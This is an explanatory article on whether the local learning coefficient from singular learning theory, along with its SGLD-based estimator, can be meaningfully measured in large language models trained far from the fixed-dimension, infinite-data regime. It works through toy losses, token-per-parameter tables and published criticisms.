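# Do fixed-dimension asymptotics justify measuring local learning coefficients in large language models?

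## What is a local learning coefficient, and what does the theory promise about it?

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) describes the region around a particular setting of a neural network's parameters. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby settings that perform almost as well shrinks as the allowed difference in performance gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over about two decades. Since 2023, researchers, many of them interested in AI safety, have estimated LLCs in neural networks, including language models. They hope that changes in the LLC during training will indicate changes in a network's internal structure.

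The theorems about λ describe the limit in which the amount of data grows without bound while the number of parameters stays fixed. The largest language models are far from that limit, with only tens of training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. It is therefore an open question how far the theorems justify measuring λ in such models. The answer depends on what λ is, what has been proved about it, and what the software that estimates it computes.

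### Parameters, losses and checkpoints

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. We write w for the full list of parameters and d for their number, which runs to trillions in the largest networks. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, so the loss is small if the model confidently predicted that token and large if it confidently predicted a different one.

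The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average loss over a finite sample of n pieces of text, and the population loss L(w) is the average over the true distribution that the text came from. λ is a property of L alone, so it does not depend on n, but nobody can compute L exactly for natural language. For language models, each piece of text is usually a context with a fixed number of tokens. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) write the training loss as a sum over the tokens of a context, averaged over n contexts that they assume are drawn independently from a large corpus.

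Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of w saved at one step of training. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and researchers estimate the LLC at one checkpoint at a time.

### The volume law

Take a point w* where the population loss has a local minimum, so that no nearby setting does better. Choose a tolerance ε > 0 and collect every w in a small ball around w* whose excess loss L(w) − L(w*) is below ε. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε goes to zero, Watanabe showed, the volume follows a law of the form

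V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for a wide class of loss functions. Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC at w* as the exponent λ in this law. The number m is the multiplicity. In most simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

Two losses with a single parameter show how the exponent λ behaves. For the loss w², the condition w² < ε holds between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the second shrinks only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower λ means that the region of low loss shrinks more slowly as ε falls.

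The third loss, (u+v)², has two parameters. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the minimum is the whole line u = −v. Inside a disc of radius 1, the near-optimal region is a strip along that line, about 2 long and √2 · ε^(1/2) wide. Only the width depends on ε, so the area shrinks like ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2, even though there are two parameters. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule. If the excess loss near the minimum is a sum of d′ squares in suitable coordinates, then λ = d′/2, and the other d − d′ directions contribute nothing.

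λ is not always half the number of curved directions. The loss w⁴ has zero second derivative at its minimum, so counting curved directions gives 0, but the correct value is 1/4. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through another case, a²b². This loss vanishes on two crossing axes, and the near-optimal region around them has an area of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the volume law needs its logarithmic factor in this case.

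The general method for computing λ comes from algebraic geometry, where λ is called the real log canonical threshold. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates, patch by patch, that turns the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ··· u_d^(2k_d), and multiplies the volume element by a factor u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For w⁴, k = 2 and h = 0, so λ = 1/4. For a²b², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a network of realistic size. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet recalls that computing the coefficient used to take roughly one PhD student per model.

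λ can also be interpreted in terms of information. Specifying the near-optimal set takes more bits as the set gets smaller, and Lau and colleagues point out that halving an already small tolerance takes about λ more bits. They also prove that λ does not depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor that lies between two positive constants, which can change c but not the exponent. The proof works only because λ is defined in the limit. At any fixed tolerance, the volume V(ε) changes with the coordinates, so a measurement at finite resolution is not guaranteed to be invariant.

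### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This d × d matrix measures, to leading order, how much the predictions change under each small change of the parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular.

A regular model's loss is shaped like a bowl near its best parameter. The near-optimal set is an ellipsoid whose d radii are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 at every such minimum, whatever the data. λ is therefore a sensible count of parameters, but it can't distinguish between two such solutions of the same model.

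The toy losses come from very small models that predict a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that depends on the parameters. If the data are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess loss is half the square of the predicted mean. The factor of one half does not affect λ.

| Predicted mean | Excess loss | Fisher information at the minimum | d/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
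| w | w²/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w² | w⁴/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u + v | (u+v)²/2 | 2 × 2 matrix of ones, not invertible | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| ab | a²b²/2 | zero matrix at the crossing point | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

Only the first model is regular. In the other three, λ is less than d/2. In general, λ ≤ d/2 when the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

Neural networks are singular for several reasons. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry exists nearly everywhere in parameter space, and Murfet calls it the boring kind in the AXRP interview. Other ways of changing the weights without changing the function depend on the solution the network has found. For example, Levine notes that the weights feeding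 into a hidden unit are completely free when the next layer multiplies that unit's output by zero everywhere. A network with many such unused parts has a lower λ than the same architecture with every part in use. So λ, unlike d/2, can differ between two checkpoints of one model, and it depends on the data distribution as well as the architecture.

### The free energy expansion

Watanabe's central theorem ties λ to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability density φ(w) over parameters, and after seeing n samples weights each parameter by how probable it made them. That weight is exp(−nL_n(w)), since nL_n(w) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. The free energy of a region B of parameter space is

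F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The lower the free energy, the larger the share of the Bayesian posterior that falls in the region. For a small ball B around a local minimum w*, the theorem gives

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_P(1).

The first term is the total loss on the data at w* and grows in proportion to n. The next two terms follow, roughly, from the volume law. The exponential gives very little weight to parameters whose excess loss is much larger than 1/n, so the integral is close to the prior volume of parameters with excess loss below 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law gives a volume of about n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), whose negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n. The last term, O_P(1), is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

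For a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models. The BIC relies on the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), by Zach Furman and Edmund Lau, presents Watanabe's expansion as a generalization of the Laplace approximation to minima that are neither unique nor bowl-shaped. Under the BIC, one should almost never prefer a large neural network, because d is enormous. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a serious mathematical error, because the Laplace approximation fails for singular models and the true penalty may be far smaller.

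The expansion also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose the loss in one region looks like a sum of ten squares (λ = 5), and the loss in another is higher by 0.01 but looks like a sum of only eight (λ = 4). In the free energy, the difference in loss favours the first region by 0.01n, and the difference in λ favours the second by log n. Up to about 650 samples, log n is larger and the simpler region has the lower free energy; beyond that, the more accurate region does. This switch is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense. The calculation leaves out the lower-order terms, and Murfet warns in the AXRP interview that these could in principle stop the predicted transition from happening in a real system. Lau and colleagues also caution that a lower λ at one point than at another is evidence that the posterior favours the first point only if the two have the same population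 loss.

A companion result covers predictions made by averaging over the whole posterior. Their expected error on new data, measured as the divergence of the prediction from the truth, is λ/n plus terms that vanish faster than 1/n. The error for the single best-fitting parameter also falls like 1/n, but with a different constant, which Murfet and colleagues describe as generally larger than λ in singular models. Both results are about Bayesian learning. Training by gradient descent is a different process, and Levine lists connecting the two as an open problem.

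### What the theorem assumes

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) summarizes the assumptions as a fixed dimension d, a closed and bounded parameter set, n independent samples from one distribution, an analytic log-likelihood ratio, and some mild conditions on the prior. The expansion then holds as n goes to infinity.

The bound on the remainder depends on d being fixed. In the regular case, Levine notes, the O_P(1) remainder converges to a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. That variable has mean d, so the "bounded" remainder contains a term of about d/2, compared with a main term of (d/2) log n. With d fixed, the main term eventually dominates because log n grows without limit, but it grows slowly and is only 13.8 at a million samples. If d grows with n, the remainder is not bounded, and the theorem does not cover the case.

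Analyticity means that the log-likelihood ratio has a convergent power series in the parameters around every point, which allows Hironaka's theorem to be applied. ReLU units violate this condition because they have a kink at zero, though many current transformers (the standard architecture for language models) use smooth substitutes. Watanabe also assumes relatively finite variance, which requires that all optimal parameters give the same predictions, and that the average squared log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and any other is at most a constant multiple of the average ratio. Both requirements hold if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

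The local version also requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, and at least as degenerate as any equally good point in the ball around it, meaning that its λ is no higher than theirs. This may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. A checkpoint from the middle of training is normally not a minimum. At a saddle point, some directions lead downhill, so the set of parameters with excess loss below ε does not shrink to nothing as ε goes to zero. The volume law therefore gives no exponent there, even though the estimator still returns a number.

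### The estimator

Rearranging the expansion suggests estimating λ by subtracting nL_n(w*) from the free energy and dividing by log n. But the free energy is an integral over millions of dimensions, which is hard to compute. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2013) instead uses a tempered posterior, in which the exponent is multiplied by an inverse temperature β smaller than 1 to flatten the distribution. At β = 1/log n, the average of nL_n(w) over this posterior has the same leading terms as the free energy. That average can be estimated from samples, without knowing the true distribution.

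Lau and colleagues made the method local. They sample from the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

in which the second term, of strength γ, keeps the samples near the trained parameters. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over that density. In words: jostle the parameters at a controlled temperature, see how much the loss rises on average, and multiply by nβ.

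The volume law explains why the product should be near λ. If the volume below excess loss e grows like e^λ, then under the tempered posterior the excess loss has a density proportional to e^(λ−1) · exp(−nβe). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). The toy losses confirm this. For w², with γ set to zero, the sampled distribution is a Gaussian of variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ = 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and λ̂ = 1/4. These answers are right at every temperature because the toy losses are pure powers. For a real network, λ̂ can depend on nβ because the loss is not a pure power.

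The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's theorem. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000. The theorem also allows β to be a constant multiple of 1/log n, and Chen and Murfet report that later work has often departed from the original value because the sampler behaves better at other temperatures.

That sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It begins at w = w* and repeats the step

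w ← w + (η/2) · [−nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where η is the step size, L_b is the loss on a random minibatch of b samples, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. The gradient pulls the parameters downhill, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise drives them outward. After a while the three balance, and from then on one records the minibatch losses and averages them. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, which is what makes the method feasible in large networks.

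This procedure can go wrong in several ways. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples have not spread out by the time recording starts, and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable, and λ̂ is too high or overflows. A very large γ outweighs the loss, so the samples reflect the localization instead of the loss landscape. Although λ cannot be negative, λ̂ can be if the chain moves into a region of lower loss than the checkpoint it started from.

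Even with perfect sampling, the proof that λ̂ tends to λ is incomplete. Watanabe's argument carries over to the localized density and shows that the method recovers some coefficient of the Gaussian-weighted free energy. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, and they say all their experiments support this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves convergence for a closely related estimator in reinforcement learning, where an agent's regret replaces the loss. That proof uses independent samples from a tempered posterior cut off sharply at the edge of a neighbourhood, and SGLD provides neither the independence nor the sharp cutoff.

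Convergence is also slow. The localized average contains a random term of order √(log n), which leaves an error of order 1/√(log n) after division by log n. Going from a million samples to a trillion doubles log n, which reduces this error by a factor of only 1.4. For a large network, the error may still be small relative to λ, because the error grows only like the square root of λ.

### What its authors claimed for it

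The claims for λ̂ grew stronger between versions of the paper. In an early version, Lau and colleagues derived the formula by dropping the lower-order terms of the expansion, and reported that on two-parameter toy models the estimates "correlate well with their true values". As a practical example, they compared two optimizers by training a network of 1.9 million parameters on images of handwritten digits, 80 times with each. One optimizer, entropy-SGD, is designed to find regions of low free energy, so its solutions should have the lower λ̂, and they did. The estimates were around 1,000, roughly a thousandth of d/2.

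In the AISTATS conference version of their paper, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) present the LLC as "a novel complexity measure" for deep networks and λ̂ as a scalable estimator of it. In the full text, they call the estimator accurate at modern network sizes, based on tests in linear networks, where the true LLC is known from theory. No theoretical value is available for an ordinary image classifier, so the evidence there is again comparative. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower λ̂ and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero in nearly every run.

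"Complexity" has a restricted meaning here. In the paper's example, a model with one parameter w computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The table is more complicated by any everyday standard, yet this model reaches it more easily. So λ measures how precisely the parameter values must be specified to pin down a solution within a given architecture, and a low λ does not guarantee that the function is simple in any other sense.

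Murfet, a co-author, was more guarded about language models in the AXRP interview, recorded after the first tests in linear networks. Murfet doubted that the absolute values of λ̂ in such models are correct, saying "most likely they're not." Murfet trusted the changes in λ̂ over training more, but saw no way to show that the estimates are accurate in larger models without fundamental theoretical advances.

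## How far are large language models from the regime the theorems describe?

Watanabe's expansion assumes a fixed model as the amount of data n goes to infinity, but developers with larger budgets usually increase the number of parameters d along with n. The expansion also gives no bound on its error at a particular n and d. For a network of a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, it could be accurate to three digits or wrong by a factor of ten without contradicting the theorem.

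The strongest objection is that no theorem connects λ̂ in a large language model to λ. The coefficient λ depends on the shape of the loss at tolerances that might be too small to resolve even with all the text ever written, while the estimator works at a much coarser tolerance. If the loss has a different shape at the two scales, λ̂ describes the coarse one, and the results about posteriors and prediction error that make λ interesting do not apply to λ̂. Watanabe (2024) acknowledges the gap in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, writing that even a huge sample is "far smaller than the infinity" for a deep network.

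### Tokens per parameter

The usual rough measure of how much data a model has seen for its size is the number of training tokens divided by d. The best-known reference value is about 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at in 2022 by asking how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, restate the derivation. After training on D tokens, a model's loss is close to

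E + A/d^a + B/D^b,

where E is the part of text that nobody could predict and the other constants come from fitting many training runs. Training costs about 6dD arithmetic operations. Because the exponents a and b are nearly equal, the best use of a hundredfold larger budget is to multiply both d and D by about ten. A developer who follows this rule never gets any closer to the fixed-dimension limit, however much it spends. The rule is still in use: *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measures training budgets in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter.

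Many developers train small models for much longer than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Recent technical reports show how much longer. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) all describe large mixture-of-experts models. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so it uses only a small share of its parameters for any one token. *K2-Horizon* also covers several smaller, ordinary (dense) models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a token count for Olmo 3 7B, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives counts for the Qwen3 and Pythia families. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released with public checkpoints, matters most here because researchers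 have measured LLCs in its models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Total parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal rule | | | 20 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 16 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 379 billion | 40 | 640 |
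| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 748 billion | 60 | 2,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 284 billion | 110 | 2,500 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 trillion | 34.8 billion | 630 | 630 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 7 billion | 850 | 850 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 5.03 trillion | 1.08 billion | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 0.6 billion | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 6.9 billion | 43 | 43 |
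| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 1 billion | 300 | 300 |
| Pythia 1B at step 1,000 | 2 billion | 1 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia 14M | 300 billion | 14 million | 21,000 | 21,000 |

The token counts cover only the main pre-training stage. The total parameter count for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes 196 billion in a lookup memory, and its token count includes images as well as text.

In the theorems, d is the total parameter count, because every trainable parameter is a coordinate of the space whose volume λ describes. By that count, the largest open models have close to 20 training tokens per parameter, and some have fewer. *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 56 trillion tokens to reach 20. Counting only active parameters is more useful for comparing training compute, and it gives the same models far more tokens per parameter. In the largest K2-Horizon model, however, each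 token goes to only 8 of the 192 experts in a layer, so an average expert handles one token in 24. The loss depends on that expert's parameters only through those tokens, so it is flatter in their directions than the total token count would suggest.

Finished models in the table differ by a factor of almost 4,000 in tokens per total parameter. The ratio also rises within a training run, from 2 at step 1,000 of Pythia 1B to 300 at the end. "Tens of tokens per parameter" is a fair description of the largest models, but it doesn't fit many of the models on which researchers have estimated LLCs.

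### The term that grows with d

To see how a fixed-dimension result can fail, it helps to write out the remainder that the theorem calls bounded. For a regular model, the Laplace approximation gives

F_n = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ) + terms that vanish as n grows.

Here ŵ is the parameter that fits the sample best, and H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the empirical loss at ŵ. Its eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d are the curvatures of the loss in d perpendicular directions, and log det H is the sum of their logarithms. With d fixed, the third, fourth and fifth terms converge to constants, which is why the theorem can put them into O(1). But each term is or contains a sum over the d directions, so it is about twice as large in a model with twice as many parameters. These terms are in addition to the chi-squared variable that Levine points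 out, whose mean is also proportional to d.

These terms can determine which solution a Bayesian posterior gives more probability. Suppose two minima have the same loss, and each constrains a billion directions. If the curvatures at the first are 1% higher in every direction, half the log-determinant is about 5 million higher there, which favors the second. At a million samples, where log n is 13.8, the second minimum's λ would have to be about 360,000 larger to cancel that advantage. Comparing only the values of λ would miss this difference.

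A simpler version of the calculation shows how much data would be enough. Take a loss that is exactly quadratic around w*, ignore sampling noise, and use a Gaussian prior with variance 1 centred on w*. The free energy is then nL(w*) plus a penalty of

½ · Σ log(1 + n·h_i),

with the sum running over all d directions. If n·h_i is large, direction i contributes about ½ log n + ½ log h_i. If n·h_i is far below 1, it contributes almost nothing, because the data have not yet told the model anything about that direction that the prior didn't.

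If half of the curvatures are 1 and the other half are 10⁻⁸, then with a million samples each steep direction adds 6.9 to the penalty and each shallow one adds 0.005. The model is regular, so λ = d/2, but the penalty is only about half of λ log n, and it grows with log n at a rate of about d/4. Whatever the value of d, the shallow directions contribute little until n approaches 10⁸.

The total penalty needs far more data than its rate of growth does to come close to its asymptotic value. If every curvature is 0.01, then at a million samples each direction contributes 4.6 to the penalty, where the leading term predicts 6.9. Reducing that discrepancy below 5% would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, but the rate of growth is already right to one part in 10,000. Since λ is the rate and not the total, the constant terms cause less error in an estimate of λ than in a prediction of the free energy. Estimating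 λ still requires n times the curvature to be large in every constrained direction, meaning every direction in which the loss rises at all. Exactly flat directions cause no error, because they contribute nothing to λ or to the penalty at any n. Almost flat directions do cause error, because they count fully towards λ but a finite sample cannot detect them.

### When data and parameters grow together

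Statisticians also study the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity with their ratio held constant. The compute-optimal rule prescribes the same scaling if each token counts as a sample. In *Statistical mechanics of high-dimensional inference*, Advani and Ganguli (2016) work out how this limit affects linear regression. They write that classical statistics gives sharp answers as n/d goes to infinity, but that modern problems have a finite n/d, where the answers are different.

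Least squares is the simplest example. Suppose an output is a linear function of d Gaussian inputs plus noise of variance σ², and we fit the d coefficients to n observations. The excess risk is the expected squared error on new data beyond the unavoidable σ². The fixed-dimension formula for it is σ²d/n. Dividing by 2σ² to convert squared error into log loss gives d/(2n), which is the λ/n of Watanabe's theory with λ = d/2. But the exact excess risk, for n > d + 1, is

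σ²d/(n − d − 1).

In the proportional limit this becomes σ²/(n/d − 1), the form that Advani and Ganguli derive. It agrees with the classical formula when n is much larger than d. Otherwise the classical formula underestimates the error.

| n/d | Exact risk divided by σ²d/n | Range of curvatures in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.09 to 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.60 to 1.50 |
| 43 | 1.02 | 0.72 to 1.33 |
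| 300 | 1.003 | 0.89 to 1.12 |

The last column shows where the error comes from. Even if the population loss has a curvature of exactly 1 in every direction, the curvatures of the empirical loss spread out between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². The extra error comes from the directions that happen to come out shallow, because the sample constrains them only weakly. As n falls towards d, the lowest curvature reaches zero and the risk of least squares goes to infinity. A prior keeps the risk finite. By Advani and Ganguli's formula, the best quadratic penalty leaves just under 10% of the variance in the coefficients unexplained when n equals d and the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. Even so, how that error shrinks as the noise falls depends on whether n is below, equal to or above d, and a theory that fixes d and then sends n to infinity does not cover this transition.

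An error of 5% at 20 samples per parameter is small, and so is the effect on the free energy. In this example, the spread lowers half the log-determinant by an average of only 0.013 per parameter at n = 20d, compared with a leading term of ½ log n. If language models were like well-conditioned linear regression and tokens were like independent samples, a ratio of 20 would be enough.

But the ratio of samples to parameters cannot by itself show whether a model is in the regime the theorems describe. If the half-shallow model above has 1,000 parameters and a million samples, it has 1,000 samples per parameter, fifty times the compute-optimal ratio, yet its penalty still grows at half the rate that λ implies. Plain least squares avoids this problem, because stretching an input only rescales its coefficient and leaves the predictions unchanged. The problem affects samplers with a localization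 term and Bayesian posteriors, where the prior dominates wherever the data are weak. Whether the theorems apply therefore depends heavily on how widely the curvatures of a trained network are spread, which tokens per parameter does not measure.

Watanabe doubts that λ can be replaced with a quantity defined in the proportional limit. The limit exists for models with a homogeneous structure, such as linear regression, where every parameter plays the same kind of role. It may not exist for layered networks with complicated singularities, and Watanabe leaves their large-scale behaviour as an important problem for future work.

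### Vaintrob's two arguments

The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob makes the most direct version of the objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory). Vaintrob accepts that for any fixed network, the theorem's prediction is right beyond some n, but doubts whether any real network reaches that n, and gives two general reasons.

The first problem is the dimension d, the number of parameters. Neural networks have so many that the error at finite n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in some power of d. In the worst case, guaranteeing that the prediction holds would take exponentially many samples. An appeal to the theorem's correctness would then be, in Vaintrob's phrase, "true but boring," because that many samples could never exist for a network with a billion parameters.

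The second reason is that a real network only approximates the idealized solution researchers often use to explain it, such as one that computes an exact Fourier transform. They read the singularities off the idealized solution, but the real network's units cannot reproduce that function perfectly, and its arithmetic has finite precision. The theorem requires the idealized loss and the true loss to coincide exactly in the limit of infinite data, because almost any small change to a singular loss makes it regular. Apart from symmetries built into the architecture, whose effect Vaintrob considers small, we should therefore expect the true λ to be that of a bowl-shaped minimum.

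A one-parameter loss illustrates the second argument. For w⁴, λ = 1/4. A slight mismatch that changes the loss to w⁴ + 0.001w² raises λ to 1/2, and λ would still be 1/2 if the coefficient were a billion times smaller. At moderate tolerances the added term has little effect. When ε falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, the near-optimal interval shrinks by a factor of 3.2, as it would for w⁴. The new term dominates only at tolerances well below 10⁻⁶. Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, the interval shrinks tenfold, as it would for w². An estimator working at the coarser scale would return roughly 1/4, which is the wrong value for λ but describes the loss well at the scale the data can resolve.

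The second argument therefore weakens the claim that λ̂ estimates λ more than it weakens the claim that λ̂ measures something real. Vaintrob would largely agree. In the post, Vaintrob praises much of the experimental work and recommends describing its results in terms from statistical physics, as free energies, susceptibilities and heat capacities, without assuming that a singularity explains them.

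The first argument is weaker than it sounds, as Vaintrob also points out. For many complex systems, theory allows exponentially large errors or waiting times in the worst case, but those seen in practice are modest. The two arguments show that the theorem shouldn't be assumed to apply by default, but not that it fails in a given network, so Vaintrob turns to particular cases, including networks trained on modular addition and matrices whose singular values follow a power law. Theorists of deep learning often take a similar approach. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend the use of limits that no real network reaches, such as infinite width or depth, and describe a field in which researchers prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. By that standard, a fixed-dimension theory can be useful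 far outside its proven range if its numerical predictions turn out right, though its proponents also have to find out where it breaks down.

### Dependent tokens and imperfect models

So far each token has counted as one sample. The theorem requires n independent samples from a single distribution, and tokens meet neither condition. Each token depends heavily on the ones before it. If a whole context is one sample, as in Chen and Murfet's formulation, n shrinks by a factor of the context length. *K2-Horizon* describes pre-training on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Its largest model was trained on about 1.8 billion sequences and has roughly 200 parameters for each. Even the 0.9B model, trained on 4,700 tokens per parameter, has more parameters than training sequences. Finzi and colleagues similarly observe that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

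Counting sequences probably exaggerates the shortage, since a sequence of 8,192 tokens contains far more information than a single number in a regression. But the token is not a natural unit either. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens and notes that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares. The data also change during training. The largest K2-Horizon model switched to a new mixture of sources partway through pre-training, and then to more carefully selected text. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pre-training data are synthetic, and some of these are rewrites of existing text, so they are not independent of the originals.

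Some guarantees hold even when tokens are dependent. Finzi and colleagues prove one for models with one parameter per 20 tokens. It bounds how much higher a compressed version of the model's loss would be if each token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same. For typical values the bound is about 1.8 nats per token (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), compared with a training loss of about 2. This is loose, but it is explicit, holds at finite n and d, and improves as models grow along the compute-optimal path. The theory of λ has no comparable bound for language models.

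The other broken assumption is that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The fitted formula for the loss suggests that no language model can, since the term A/d^a is positive for every finite d. Without exact representation, the relatively finite variance condition can fail, in which case, as Watanabe notes, the free energy follows a different law. For example, two parameter settings can have the same population loss but make different predictions, and their total losses on n samples then differ by a random amount of order √n. At a million samples √n is 1,000, and fluctuations of that size can easily obscure a λ log n term.

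### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse also objects to the infinite-data limit, but for a different reason. Skalse wants to know why neural networks generalize, or do well on new data, when many of the ways they could fit their training data would generalize badly. This is puzzling when data are scarce, as in one of Skalse's examples, a network with 500,000 parameters that learns well from 50,000 images. With unlimited data, classical learning theory already explains why any well-behaved model generalizes, so a theorem about that limit adds little.

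As with the lookup-table example, Skalse's point here is that a low λ does not guarantee a simple function. Skalse describes a 15-parameter model that represents polynomials of degree up to four, and claims that its lowest λ belongs to a needlessly complicated polynomial. In the comments on the post, Murfet was not sure that the claim holds for this model, but agreed that models with this property exist. Murfet answered that λ measures complexity relative to a given model, whereas Skalse has in mind the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

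That dispute is about what λ would explain if we knew it, so the accuracy of λ̂ in language models is not evidence for or against Skalse's argument about generalization.

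## Which sample size does the measurement depend on?

The number of tokens per parameter measures how much data a model was trained on relative to its size. Researchers estimate the LLC after training, from a saved checkpoint, and the n in the estimator's formula does not have to be the size of the training set. Papers on LLC estimation use n for three different quantities, and the objection that large models have too little data has a different answer for each.

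### Three quantities called n

"Sample size" could refer to three quantities. The first is the size of the training set. The second is the size of the estimation sample, the data on which the estimator evaluates the loss L_n. Chen and Murfet define n this way. A researcher can choose this sample freely, and it may include text from outside the training set. The third is the product nβ, the inverse temperature, which multiplies the loss in the sampled distribution.

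In practice the experimenter sets nβ directly. Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10 for Pythia 6.9B, with a localization strength γ of 300. The standard software for these measurements takes nβ as a single number, and the examples in DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* (2026) use 30. Values of nβ are comparable only between studies that define the loss in the same way. Averaging the loss over a 1,000-token context, instead of summing it, has the same effect as dividing nβ by 1,000.

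The definition of λ contains none of these quantities. If two training runs used different amounts of text but ended at exactly the same parameters, λ would be the same for both. A network doesn't need training to have an LLC. In one test, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* set the parameters of a small ReLU network at random, generated data from that network, and ran the estimator on samples of 100 to 100,000 data points. So a low number of training tokens per parameter does not by itself invalidate a measurement.

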